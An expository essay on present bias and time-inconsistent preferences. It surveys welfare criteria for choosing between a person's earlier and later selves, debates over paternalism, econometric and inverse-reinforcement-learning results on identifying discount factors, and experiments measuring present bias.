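The simplest option is to infer whatever the person prefers when she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the best argument for this, which is that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. That would be a good reason to trust the woman's preference at the door if she had earlier misjudged how unpleasant exercise would be. But in the example she has misjudged nothing, since she puts the utilities at −16 and 30 on both occasions and changes only the weights.

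The main objection is that her current preference changes over time, so an adviser who always served it would help her buy the membership and then help her leave it unused.

The long-run criterion avoids this by setting β to 1, which removes present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin motivate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but when 1 April came, most people would be inclined to put the work off, which their "long-run selves" do not appreciate. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore judge outcomes from an imagined earlier date, when the person has nothing to decide and no cost or reward is immediate.

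The hyperbola in the gym example has no β, but evaluating the plan earlier has an effect similar to setting β to 1. Ten steps before the purchase, the three weights are 1/11, 1/12 and 1/13, which are nearly equal. The plan's value divided by the weight on the purchase is about 9.7, and this figure approaches 13 as the plan is evaluated earlier.

But the long-run criterion can conflict with every choice the person makes. Suppose the later benefit of exercise is 25 instead of 30. When she can join, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 25/3 ≈ −0.67. At the door, she values exercising at −16 + 25/2 = −3.5. She would turn exercise down both times, even though the long-run criterion values the plan at −1 − 16 + 25 = +8.

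### Is the long-run self the true one?

One argument for inferring the long-run preference is that the person holds it nearly all the time. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, β affects her choice between day 30 and day 31 only on day 30 itself, so she holds the long-run preference on the 30 earlier dates (days 0 to 29) and the short-run preference on one. Bernheim and Rangel reply that there are other ways to count. If we count the decisions people actually face, the short-run preference might be more common. People may also judge best in a situation they rarely face.

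With a true hyperbola, even which preference a person holds on more dates can depend on when we start counting. In the opening example, the woman prefers the $110 on days 0 to 20 and the $100 on days 22 to 30, so she prefers the $110 on 21 dates and the $100 on nine. If we start counting on day 15, she prefers the $110 on six dates and the $100 on nine.

Strotz himself used the word "true" for the steep discount function that he thought most people are born with. He thought this function might stop being a person's true one only if upbringing had changed their tastes, and not just their behaviour.

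The long-run criterion also assumes that we can divide impatience into a bias, β, and a legitimate remainder, δ. In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the β-δ model as useful and tractable but grant that, like every model, it isn't correct. Even if β helps to predict behaviour, it need not correspond to a separate, mistaken part of the mind.

The long-run criterion is therefore easier to defend for particular decisions than as a way to discover a person's true self. Putting off the unpleasant work adds an extra hour of it, and beforehand the person would consistently say the delay isn't worth that. The criterion much less clearly represents her preference when she would refuse the plan at every date on which she could act, as with the benefit of 25.

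### Looking for agreement between dates

Another approach is to treat the person's selves at different times like Strotz's brothers, and recommend a change only if it makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. This approach is attractive because nobody has to take sides between the selves. Never joining the gym is a Pareto improvement on joining and then going home, because it saves the first self a cost of 1 and leaves the later ones no worse off. But the criterion can't settle whether she should exercise, because exercising makes the self at the door worse off and the self who receives the benefit better off.

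Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel point out that saving everything until the last day then counts as optimal, because any change would hurt the self on that day, who cares about nothing earlier. This is true even for a person with β = 1, whose plans never conflict.

Their own rule is based on choices instead of selves. Option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They treat the decision date as an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect her choice but should not matter to someone choosing for her. We could remove the conflict by treating "x chosen on day 0" and "x chosen on day 30" as different options. But an adviser choosing for her would then face another option, "x chosen by the adviser", and we could infer nothing about it from her own choices.

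Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles and that it ranks at least as many pairs as any other rule that never overrules a choice.

For a sophisticated planner with quasi-hyperbolic weights and no negative utilities, they derive an exact test. Let U be the value of a stream of rewards by her ordinary weights on the first date: 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. Let W be its value by the steeper weights 1, βδ, (βδ)² and so on. Then x is unambiguously better than y exactly when

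W(x) > U(y)

W is lower because she may face new temptations along the way. At each date, she might swap the rest of x for an immediate reward that she values slightly more at the time. A chain of such swaps, seen from the first date, applies β repeatedly, so setting out towards x may be worth as little as W(x).

The cinema coupon shows how little this test can settle. The films on the four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1:

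| Film | U on the first Saturday | W on the first Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 3 | 3 |
| Good | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Great | 4 | 2 |
| Johnny Depp | 6.5 | 1.625 |

The rule ranks only one pair, placing the mediocre film above the good one, the reverse of the long-run ranking. The Depp film would have to be worth more than 24 to rank above the mediocre one. If we add a decision date one week earlier, when all four films are still in the future, the rule ranks no pair.

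Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that when periods are short, the rule may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement. For example, if each period is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is close to 1, a reward a year away must be about 135 million times as large as one today to be unambiguously better.

The rule can rank more options if some choices are excluded. Bernheim and Rangel consider counting only plans that a person makes all at once and cannot revise, because each of these reflects a single point of view. For ordinary saving decisions, the best plan is then the one she prefers on the first date. Her later selves might disagree about what she should have consumed earlier, but nobody can observe choices about the past. If the first period is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion, since β reduces the weight of everything after that period equally. The drawback is that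 this restriction excludes all the choices people make step by step.

### Temptation and consistent preferences

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, offer an interpretation in which the person's preferences never change. They define preferences over menus, the sets of options from which she will choose later. In their example, a consumer can keep her savings at hand or lock them up. She locks them up, although she would spend heavily if they were at hand. On the usual view, her earlier and later selves disagree. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that she may have one ranking at every date:

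1. savings locked up and low spending;
2. savings at hand and high spending;
3. savings at hand and low spending.

Resisting an available temptation costs her so much that she does better to give in, and better still if the temptation is absent.

In the gym example, this would mean the woman is always best off if she is bound to exercise, and worst off if she is free to leave but forces herself to stay. A good adviser would offer to bind her in advance, but would not urge her to exercise once she was at the door. To judge a policy, Gul and Pesendorfer ask whether she would vote for it when it is introduced. This gives a clear answer without weighing one self against another. However, they also show that no finite set of choices can distinguish changing preferences from suitably chosen temptation preferences.

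*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) raises the more damaging objection that choices may no longer reveal well-being once it depends on which options are available. Bernheim considers someone whose well-being is her enjoyment of the chosen option minus her guilt at not choosing the most virtuous one. Suppose exercise gives enjoyment of 0, staying at home gives 5, and skipping an available gym costs 10 in guilt. She exercises whenever the gym is open, because 0 is better than 5 − 10 = −5. Yet she would be better off if the gym closed, because she could then stay at home without guilt and get 5.

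Now suppose staying at home gives −5. She still always exercises, but closing the gym would make her worse off. The two women behave identically, and a vote on closing the gym might not distinguish them, because voting for closure could cause the same guilt. Bernheim considers extra assumptions that would make choices informative again. He finds that observing choices can't test these assumptions, and that one natural candidate rules out temptation models like this one.

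### Asking the person

Perhaps the person herself should decide which preference counts. Under reflective endorsement, we infer the preference she would stand by after considering both. This avoids imposing the long-run preference on someone who is content to skip the gym.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that choices can identify such a preference. If a person chooses in advance which of her choices will count, she is again choosing from a distance, so her decision can't show impartially that distant choices deserve more respect than immediate ones. We could let her choose who makes that decision, and then who makes the one before it, but the process has no natural end and the answers may conflict at every level.

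Their argument is weaker if endorsement means a considered opinion instead of another choice. At the door, she might sincerely say that she ought to go in while turning to leave. Only her behaviour would then differ between the two dates, not her opinion. If her opinion changed at the door as well, the adviser would again face two conflicting preferences.

The criteria give different advice in the original gym example:

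| Criterion | Before joining | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Preference at the moment of choice | Join, if she will exercise (+1) | Go home (0 against −1) |
| Long-run criterion | Join and exercise (+13) | Exercise (+14) |
| Improvement for every dated self | Don't join only to go home | No advice |
| Unconflicted choices | Don't join only to go home | No advice |
| Temptation preferences | Join if she can bind herself | Go home if she is free to |
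| Reflective endorsement | Whatever she endorses | The same, if her opinion is stable |

The entry for unconflicted choices assumes that the person foresees what she will do. A naive planner joins and then goes home, although she could have chosen not to join, so her behaviour conflicts with the advice. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an observer to disregard her purchase, because she based it on a wrong prediction of its consequences.

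### Present bias as concern for the future

The long-run criterion treats β below 1 as a defect. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a β below 1 can result from caring fully about one's future. They distinguish the utility of an experience when it happens from well-being, which at each date also depends on what lies ahead. If someone has won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks, her well-being next week will already reflect it. So when she thinks today about her future well-being, the trip counts twice, once directly and once through her well-being next week.

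Suppose she gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to her well-being one, two and three periods ahead. An experience one period away has a weight of 1/2. An experience two periods away counts 1/4 directly and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 through the period in between, which again makes 1/2. Three periods away, the routes also add up to 1/2. She behaves exactly like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. In general, if well-being t periods ahead has weight γα^t, where γ here measures how vivid future well-being is to her, then

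β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α

Her plans change because, in period 1, she values well-being in period 3 both for itself and for its effect on period 2. Once period 2 arrives, she values it only for itself, so she gives period 3 less weight relative to period 2 than she did before. Galperti and Strulovici prove that a person whose preferences keep the same form at every date is consistent only if the only things she cares about directly are present consumption and next period's well-being. They compare this with grandparents who care about their grandchildren only because happy grandchildren make the parents happy.

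On this account, setting β to 1 replaces the person with someone who has an oddly narrow concern for the future. Galperti and Strulovici suggest that what she prefers in advance, with β unchanged, may be a more reasonable criterion.

The argument has several weaknesses. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the present-biased person gives an experience next period a weight of 0.665, while the exponential discounter gives it 0.95. The exponential discounter also gives more weight to every later experience, so it is hard to say she cares less about the future. The well-being formula and the usual one predict the same choices, so we can't tell from behaviour whether a person's β comes from temptation or from concern for her well-being. And the preference in advance still depends on the date, so Strotz's question arises again. Even so, Galperti and Strulovici give a good reason not to assume that every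 β below 1 reflects a mistake.

### The dispute over paternalism

The choice of criterion matters most when someone can use it to override a person's choices. As Rasmusen (2012) explains, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi argued that cigarette taxes can raise welfare because smokers harm their own later selves. Their model assumes hyperbolic discounting and measures welfare by the utility of the first self. Someone who gave more authority to the self who is smoking could reach a different conclusion about the tax.

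The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a single welfare ranking. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he values people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their preferences are coherent. A person can regard all her actions as her own, including her changes of mind, without treating any of them as a failure. This is an attractive answer to Strotz because it doesn't divide her into competing individuals. But if she wants to bind herself, giving her that opportunity now removes others later, so the conflict between her preferences at different dates returns.

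Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two other critics of paternalism, argue that policymakers lack the knowledge to correct people's preferences. Inconsistent choices don't show which preference is mistaken. Policymakers would also need to know how biased each person is and what she already does to counter the bias. If she already gets herself to exercise by arranging to meet a friend at the gym, a further penalty for staying at home might make her exercise more than she ever wanted.

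Bernheim and Rangel defend a narrower kind of intervention, which requires evidence that someone misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but we shouldn't infer that they want to be hit. By this standard, the naive planner makes a mistake when she buys the membership, because she wrongly expects to use it. Her decision to go home is not a mistake, since she knows what exercise would involve and what she would gain from it. Correcting her forecast would save her the fee without anyone deciding how much she ought to exercise.

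An adviser she has asked for help may have to go further. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) discuss software for organisations with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. They note that time inconsistency makes it hard to learn a person's "true" objective. They raise the possibility of learning her reward function by assuming one level of patience, then advising her as if she were more patient.

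For the woman at the gym, this amounts to something like the long-run criterion, and it works only if the first assumption is right. Suppose the designer knows that exercising has a utility of −16 for her and assumes that she discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9 per step. The designer would infer from her going home that the later benefit is at most 16/0.9, or about 17.8, when it is 30. Even without discounting, the plan would then seem to be worth at most 0.8 instead of 13.

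## What a record of choices cannot settle

A longer record of the woman's choices won't correct the designer's mistake if two combinations of tastes and patience lead to the same choices. This is a problem of what economists and statisticians call identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value of what the observer wants to estimate. Similarly, weighing a packed suitcase a thousand times gives its total weight very precisely, but not the weight of the clothes alone.

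### Two readings of the last Saturday

Suppose an observer knows only that someone had four Saturdays on which to write a report and wrote it on the last one. She may be the naive planner with β = 1/2, whose losses from missing the film on each successive Saturday are 3, 5, 8 and 13. She may also be a consistent person whose losses are 13, 8, 5 and 3, and who waits because she loses least on the last Saturday. Both cases produce the same record, even if the month is repeated a hundred times.

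Knowing the costs would not be enough to determine β either. If they are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the person is naive, she waits on the first Saturday if 5β is below 3, on the second if 8β is below 5, and on the third if 13β is below 8. She therefore waits all three times for any β below 0.6. If the costs are 13, 8, 5 and 3, she writes the report on the last Saturday whatever her β, whether she is naive or sophisticated.

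A choice made in advance would distinguish the two people. Suppose each has to commit to one of the four dates a week before the first Saturday. All the costs are then in the future, so β reduces them equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The naive planner picks the first Saturday and the consistent person picks the last. If the naive planner then writes the report on the last Saturday of a similar month in which she is free to choose, her two choices conflict. The conflict is evidence of present bias if her costs were the same both times and she had learned nothing new. The economists Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky have shown that it is hard to infer present bias from such a conflict without those conditions.

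### Why the discount factor drops out

Economists often have richer records, such as a household's purchases over several years. They analyse them with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks one of a few options in each period and her choice affects what she faces later. Random shocks that the observer can't see also make each option more or less attractive on the day. Under the usual assumption about these shocks, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option equals its advantage in value. For a woman who decides each week whether to exercise,

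log odds of exercising = u + βδ · m

Here u is the utility of exercising now compared with staying at home, and m is how much exercising raises the expected value of everything from next week on.

Suppose next week is the last, so the observer can work out m from the woman's choices in that week alone, and that m is 10. If she exercises half the time, the log odds are zero and u must be −10βδ. The utility of exercise is then −9 if βδ is 0.9, and −5 if βδ is 0.5. The same rate of exercise therefore fits both a patient woman who hates exercise and an impatient one who minds it less.

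The same method works for any number of periods. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the log odds give u directly. The observer then picks any β and δ and works backward one period at a time, calculating m from the later periods and setting u to account for the rest of the log odds. John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) established that choices alone cannot identify an exponential discount factor in these models. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to sophisticated planners with quasi-hyperbolic weights. Once the utility of a reference option is set to zero, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the choice probabilities for each pair of β and δ, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the assumed pair is right.

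As Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a formula for utility that happens to determine it. A better approach is to find something that changes the future but not today's utility. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For instance, the expected quality of next year's games may affect whether someone buys a console today without affecting how much she enjoys it today.

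Suppose exercise is equally unpleasant in two kinds of week but raises later value by 10 in one and by 14 in the other. The log odds that she goes then differ by 4βδ. If she goes half the time in the first kind of week and 88% of the time in the second, the difference is about 2, so βδ is about 0.5 and u is about −5.

With more periods, several values of the discount factor can produce the same response, because the factor is applied once for every period ahead. Abbring and Daljord prove that, for exponential discounting, an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set (leaving aside values close to 1), but not always to a single value.

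Separating β from δ takes at least three periods. With two, the future always carries the weight βδ, so the observer can find only the product. A third period adds the weight βδ². In the simplest case, where the person has nothing to decide in between, the observer could estimate δ by dividing her response to a change two periods ahead by her response to the same change one period ahead. Responses of 0.45 and 0.50 would give δ = 0.9 and β ≈ 0.56. But an error of 0.02 in each response could put δ anywhere from 0.83 to 0.98 and β from 0.49 to 0.63.

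Abbring and colleagues find the same weakness in their full model. Two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs (β, δ), and sometimes only one, but realistic amounts of data give a precise estimate only of their product, βδ. They recommend looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who are willing to restrict their own later choices.

### Counting equations

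In 2015 Hanming Fang and Yang Wang tried to identify naivety as well. Their model of women's decisions about mammograms had three discounting parameters: β, δ and β̂, the β a person expects to have later. They claimed that with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would identify all three, along with the utilities. Many later papers cited the result.

*A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that Fang and Wang's claim has no content. Their proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. A theorem from topology then implies that for almost all conceivable data, no parameter values satisfy every equation. Fang and Wang reasoned that since the true parameters did generate the data, they must be the only ones that fit. But any data the model can generate are among the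 rare exceptions, about which the theorem implies nothing.

Suppose a model has one unknown, a, and predicts that two measurements both equal a. Most pairs of measurements contradict the model, but if the two are equal, their value is a. Now suppose a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂. Most sets of measurements contradict this model too, but if all three are equal, their value gives only the sum, not a₁ or a₂ individually. Both models have more equations than unknowns, and the theorem applies equally to both.

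Although the proof fails, β, β̂ and δ may still be identifiable in Fang and Wang's model. Abbring and colleagues think they may well be, but their own method covers only sophisticated planners.

### Finishing at the last minute

The costs on the four Saturdays could follow any pattern, so it is easy to find two readings of the same record. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) considers an easier case for the observer. A person can do a task once before a deadline, and the payoff from doing it is drawn from the same probability distribution in every period. The observer knows the exact probability that she finishes in each period. Other researchers have used this kind of data, such as data on tax returns, to estimate present bias, or have treated finishing near the deadline as a sign of it.

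But a consistent person may also put off a task, hoping it will be easier later. Suppose someone must do a task this week or next, and each week the effort required is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A consistent person does it this week if the effort is 4, because waiting would require 5 on average. Someone with β = 1/2 counts that 5 as 2.5, so she always waits. If the effort she faces is instead equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is still 5, and she does the task this week when it requires 1. She then finishes in the first week half the time, as the consistent person does when the effort is 4 or 6, because the wider spread exactly offsets her present bias.

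Heidhues and Strack prove that this kind of offsetting is always possible. The probability that a person who hasn't yet finished will do so in a given period never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever her β and δ. For any such pattern and any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would make a sophisticated planner produce the pattern, and another would make a fully naive planner do so. Completion dates can be inconsistent with the whole model, but if they aren't, we can learn nothing about β or δ from them.

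In one of their examples, a person has to pay a parking fine within 30 days. A consistent person and a sophisticated one with β = 0.8 draw their costs from slightly different distributions of the same type. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. If they still haven't paid by the last day, each pays with a probability of just over 73%.

In practice, researchers estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack test this on a consistent person, whose true β is 1, with five periods and uniformly distributed payoffs. The observer knows the completion probabilities, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that δ is 1, but assumes the wrong shape. The best-fitting β for a naive planner is then 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic, 0.63 with a Laplace and 0.56 with an extreme-value distribution.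 The normal distribution fits so well that the error would be hard to detect in real data. People may still finish late because of present bias, but estimates of β from completion dates alone deserve little trust without independent evidence about how costs vary.

### What a known planner leaves open

Researchers who build machines that learn preferences face the same problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting a model of how reward functions lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out how much such a program could learn under very favourable conditions. The program is given the person's discount function, how she plans and what situations her actions lead to, and its data on her behaviour include the exact probability of each action.

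They define noisy versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. In all three, a person in situation s takes action a with

probability proportional to exp(α · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value she expects from action a in situation s, and α is a noise parameter. The larger α is, the more reliably she picks the best option. The three kinds of planner calculate Q differently, and only the resolute planner's Q depends on the date as well as the situation.

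This rule responds only to differences between the options in a situation. Adding 5 to the value of every option at the gym door multiplies each exponential by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two reward functions therefore produce identical behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ, called a potential, which can vary between situations but not between actions in the same situation. Replacing one such reward function with the other is known as potential shaping. Theorem 6 in Skalse and Abate's paper establishes that a sophisticated planner's behaviour determines her reward function up to potential shaping, with Q calculated in the sophisticated way. Theorem 7 establishes the same for naive planners, with the naive Q. "Up to" means that the observer can rule out every reward function outside this family and none inside it. The family is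 large, because any choice of Φ produces a member.

The gym example shows how much the members can differ. Here are two reward functions for a naive planner with weights 1/(1+t):

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the door | −1 | −1 |
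| Best course without discounting | Join and exercise (+13) | Join and go home (+1) |

The woman who wants to be fit buys the membership expecting to exercise, while the one who likes being a member buys it expecting to go home. At each decision they give the same values to the options, so they choose with the same probabilities, however noisy their choices are. An adviser who followed the long-run criterion would urge the first to exercise and the second to stay at home, but could not tell from any record of their behaviour in this environment which woman was which.

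Theorem 8 generalises the example. Let f and g be any of the three behavioural models, and let d₁ and d₂ be discount functions that differ at some delay the person could face. Then there is an environment in which every reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ such that

f(R₁) = f(R₂) under d₁, but g(R₁) ≠ g(R₂) under d₂

The proof adds an immediate reward x to one option and a reward of x/d₁(t), received after t steps, to the other. Someone who discounts by d₁ values both additions at x, so her behaviour doesn't change. For example, if d₁(t) = 1/(1+t), 10 now and 30 two steps later are each worth 10 to her. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the later addition at 24.3, so a large enough x reverses which option is best for him.

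Theorem 8 uses a specially built environment, but Theorem 9 covers almost any environment in which actions affect what happens next, provided that d₁ and d₂ weight a one-step delay differently. Its proof adds x to the reward for entering some situation and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for leaving it. Both theorems also show that R₁ and R₂ can have different best policies under exponential discounting. So even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter may not be enough to determine what would be best for her by a more patient standard.

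This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to predict the same person's choices in the same environment. It also isn't unique to hyperbolic discounting, since the theorems apply to two exponential discount functions with different rates. It causes more trouble when people are inconsistent, because an adviser then has more reason to judge their outcomes by a discount function other than their own.

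Skalse and Abate's results cover only environments in which every sequence of decisions ends within a fixed number of steps, partly because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. They include no exact counterpart to Theorems 6 and 7 for resolute planners. Each concerns a single environment, and watching the person in others could narrow down her reward function. But they also assume that the discount function is known, and real observers seldom know it, so inferring her rewards may be harder in practice.

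### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how she plans. In their model, a planner p is a rule that turns her reward function R into her behaviour π. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because p could be a rule that produces π whatever R is. Seeing her in more environments doesn't help, because the rule can produce her behaviour there too.

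The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many curves pass through the same points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits yields π after one short extra instruction, "apply p to R", so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π:

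- The woman wants nothing and behaves as she does by fixed rule.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants, at every moment, not to do what she is doing, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account, in which she wants to be fit but is present-biased, is more complex than the absurd ones because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an account about as simple as the sensible one. In this reversed account, she wants the opposite of everything we thought and always aims for the opposite of what she wants.

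The argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. The claim is only that this won't happen in a reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The earlier point, that any reward function fits any behaviour, doesn't depend on the language.

One reply is that nobody has to infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They say that observers need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, and that people must share some of these because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Even quite modest assumptions can rule out many possibilities. If we assume that the woman is a noisy naive planner with a known discount function, only one family of reward functions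 remains possible. If we assume that exercise improves her health and that she cares about her health, we can rule out the woman in the table who gets no later benefit from exercise.

The reply seems right about the absurd accounts, but it is weaker on whether a β below 1 is a bias or part of what a person wants. People disagree about that, and the assumptions that exclude the absurd accounts are compatible with either answer.

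### What restores identification

Several kinds of data and assumptions can help, each with a different part of the problem:

| Addition | What it can help reveal | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A binding choice in advance, compared with a free choice later | Present bias | β reduces all future options equally, so it affects only the later choice |
| A circumstance that changes only the future | Discount factors | Today's utility is fixed, so her response reflects the weight she gives the future |
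| A second environment | The reward function | Differences that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another |
| Assumptions about the shape of utility | The exponential discount factor | Some discount factors would require utilities of the wrong shape |
| Contracts that pay according to her own later behaviour | Naivety | What she will pay for them depends on what she expects to do |
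| Her willingness to pay to keep waiting | Present bias | It helps to separate impatience from the hope of a lower cost |

To see how a second environment helps, suppose another gym provides the later benefit two steps after exercise instead of one. At its door, the woman who wants to be fit values exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6, while the one who likes being a member still values it at −1, so they would now go at different rates. But this calculation uses the known weights 1/2 and 1/3. If the observer didn't know the discount function, the weight at the new delay would be another unknown.

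Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, cite an earlier proof that two suitably different environments are enough to recover the utilities of one class of noisy planners with a known exponential discount rate. They also give conditions under which an automated investment manager could recover both a client's utilities and a general pattern of discounting from the client's investment and consumption policy. But their finite-horizon model attaches the weights to calendar dates, such as the year when a child starts college. As with the calendar-weight person in the opening example, such weights don't by themselves make plans inconsistent, so the result doesn't solve the problem for someone whose discount function is always measured from the present.

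Assumptions about utility can replace extra data. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that properties such as monotonicity (more is better) and concavity (each extra unit adds less) can identify an exponential discount factor. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) identifies β, δ and the utilities for sophisticated planners with a fixed last period, using how their choice probabilities change over time.

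Knowing what people would pay to keep waiting helps an observer interpret delay before a deadline. Someone waiting for a convenient day to do a task has fewer chances left each day, so the value of waiting falls quickly as the deadline approaches. It falls more slowly for someone who is merely impatient. Heidhues and Strack calculate how much an observer could learn from this about a sophisticated planner without assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs. They return to the consistent person with uniformly distributed payoffs and suppose that the observer knows exactly what she would pay to keep waiting in each period. With five periods, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits the data, even if the observer correctly sets δ to 1. With 20 periods, the data narrow β to a small range if the observer already knows δ, but a β of 0.84 still fits if the observer doesn't.

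## Measuring present bias and ruling out other explanations

Everyday records seldom include the same choice made twice, once in advance and once on the day. Experimenters can have people make both choices, and can control the options, the dates and much of what people know. The best-known estimates of β from such experiments range from 0.83 to 0.97, with more present bias for unpleasant work than for money. But people also change their minds because they are hungry, short of cash, better informed or unsure how to value a distant reward, and each of these reasons implies something different about what they want.

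### Sooner-or-later choices about money

The simplest experiments offer a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and vary the delays. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both delays got shorter. Like the same-day choices described earlier, this is evidence against stationarity but doesn't show that anyone would abandon a plan.

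Most such experiments use money, which creates another problem. A discount function applies to what people experience, and they need not spend a payment on the day it arrives. If the woman in the opening example can borrow $100 overnight for less than $10, she can choose the $110, spend the borrowed $100 today and have money left after repaying the loan. She should then choose the $110 on both decision dates, however present-biased she is. A consistent person with an unpaid bill and no credit might take the $100. Researchers who rely on money choices can therefore miss present bias in people who have savings and mistakenly infer it in people who don't. Many participants also don't choose the option that would make them richest, and it is unclear how they decide.

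Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They chose once with the $100 available immediately and once with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the delayed $100 had become immediate, the same students chose again.

A hyperbolic discounter should demand more for waiting when the $100 is immediate than when it is four weeks away. Only three of the 117 students gave exactly this pattern of answers. About 48% gave the same answer both times they were asked about the same dated payments, and almost 60% gave answers within $1 of each other. Of the 61 whose answers differed at all, 37 had become less patient and 24 more patient, a split that could be due to chance. On the first date, 25 of these 61 had looked like exponential discounters, so a single session would have misclassified them.

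A shortage of cash probably explains some of the changes. Twenty-five students refused every delayed amount, even $110, in at least one of the lists with an immediate $100. They included 18 of the 37 who became less patient.

Delayed payments are also less certain than immediate ones, and collecting them may take more trouble. Some experimenters therefore delay every payment by at least a day and at most a week, so that all are equally inconvenient. But β then reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, so it no longer affects the choice between them and the experiment can't measure present bias.

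### Choices about work

Unpleasant work is a better test because people feel the unpleasantness when they do the work. In 2015, the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger published an experiment in which people decided how to divide tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again on the first date.

To see how such choices can reveal β, suppose a person has one unit of work to do and does a share x of it on the first date. The effort costs x^κ, where a κ above 1 means that each extra task is more unpleasant than the last, and δ is 1. In advance, β reduces the cost of both dates equally, so she divides the work in half. On the first working date she minimises

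x^κ + β(1 − x)^κ

which means choosing x so that

(x/(1 − x))^(κ−1) = β

If κ is 2 and she now does 45% of the work on the first date, β is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated a β of 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money.

Halevy doubts that the difference comes from work itself. Participants made their advance choices about work in a laboratory and their later ones online, and in the main version the two sets of choices had unequal chances of being carried out. When the researchers equalised the chances in a second version, people's choices changed significantly only at high "interest rates" (rates of exchange between tasks on the two dates).

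However, other studies have found a similar gap between money and work. The economists Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined estimates from experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. Average present bias was often statistically insignificant for money but larger and significant for work. They judged that selective reporting, the tendency to publish some results more readily than others, had only a modest effect on the studies of work.

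Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. It made little difference whether the future date was near or far, as the quasi-hyperbolic function, unlike a smooth hyperbola, predicts.

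Participants also predicted how much work they would choose when the day came. They foresaw less than a quarter of their own present bias, which puts them close to the naive planner. Augenblick and Rabin found a second source of error, projection bias, in which people judge future work too much by how they feel at the moment.

### Asking again about food

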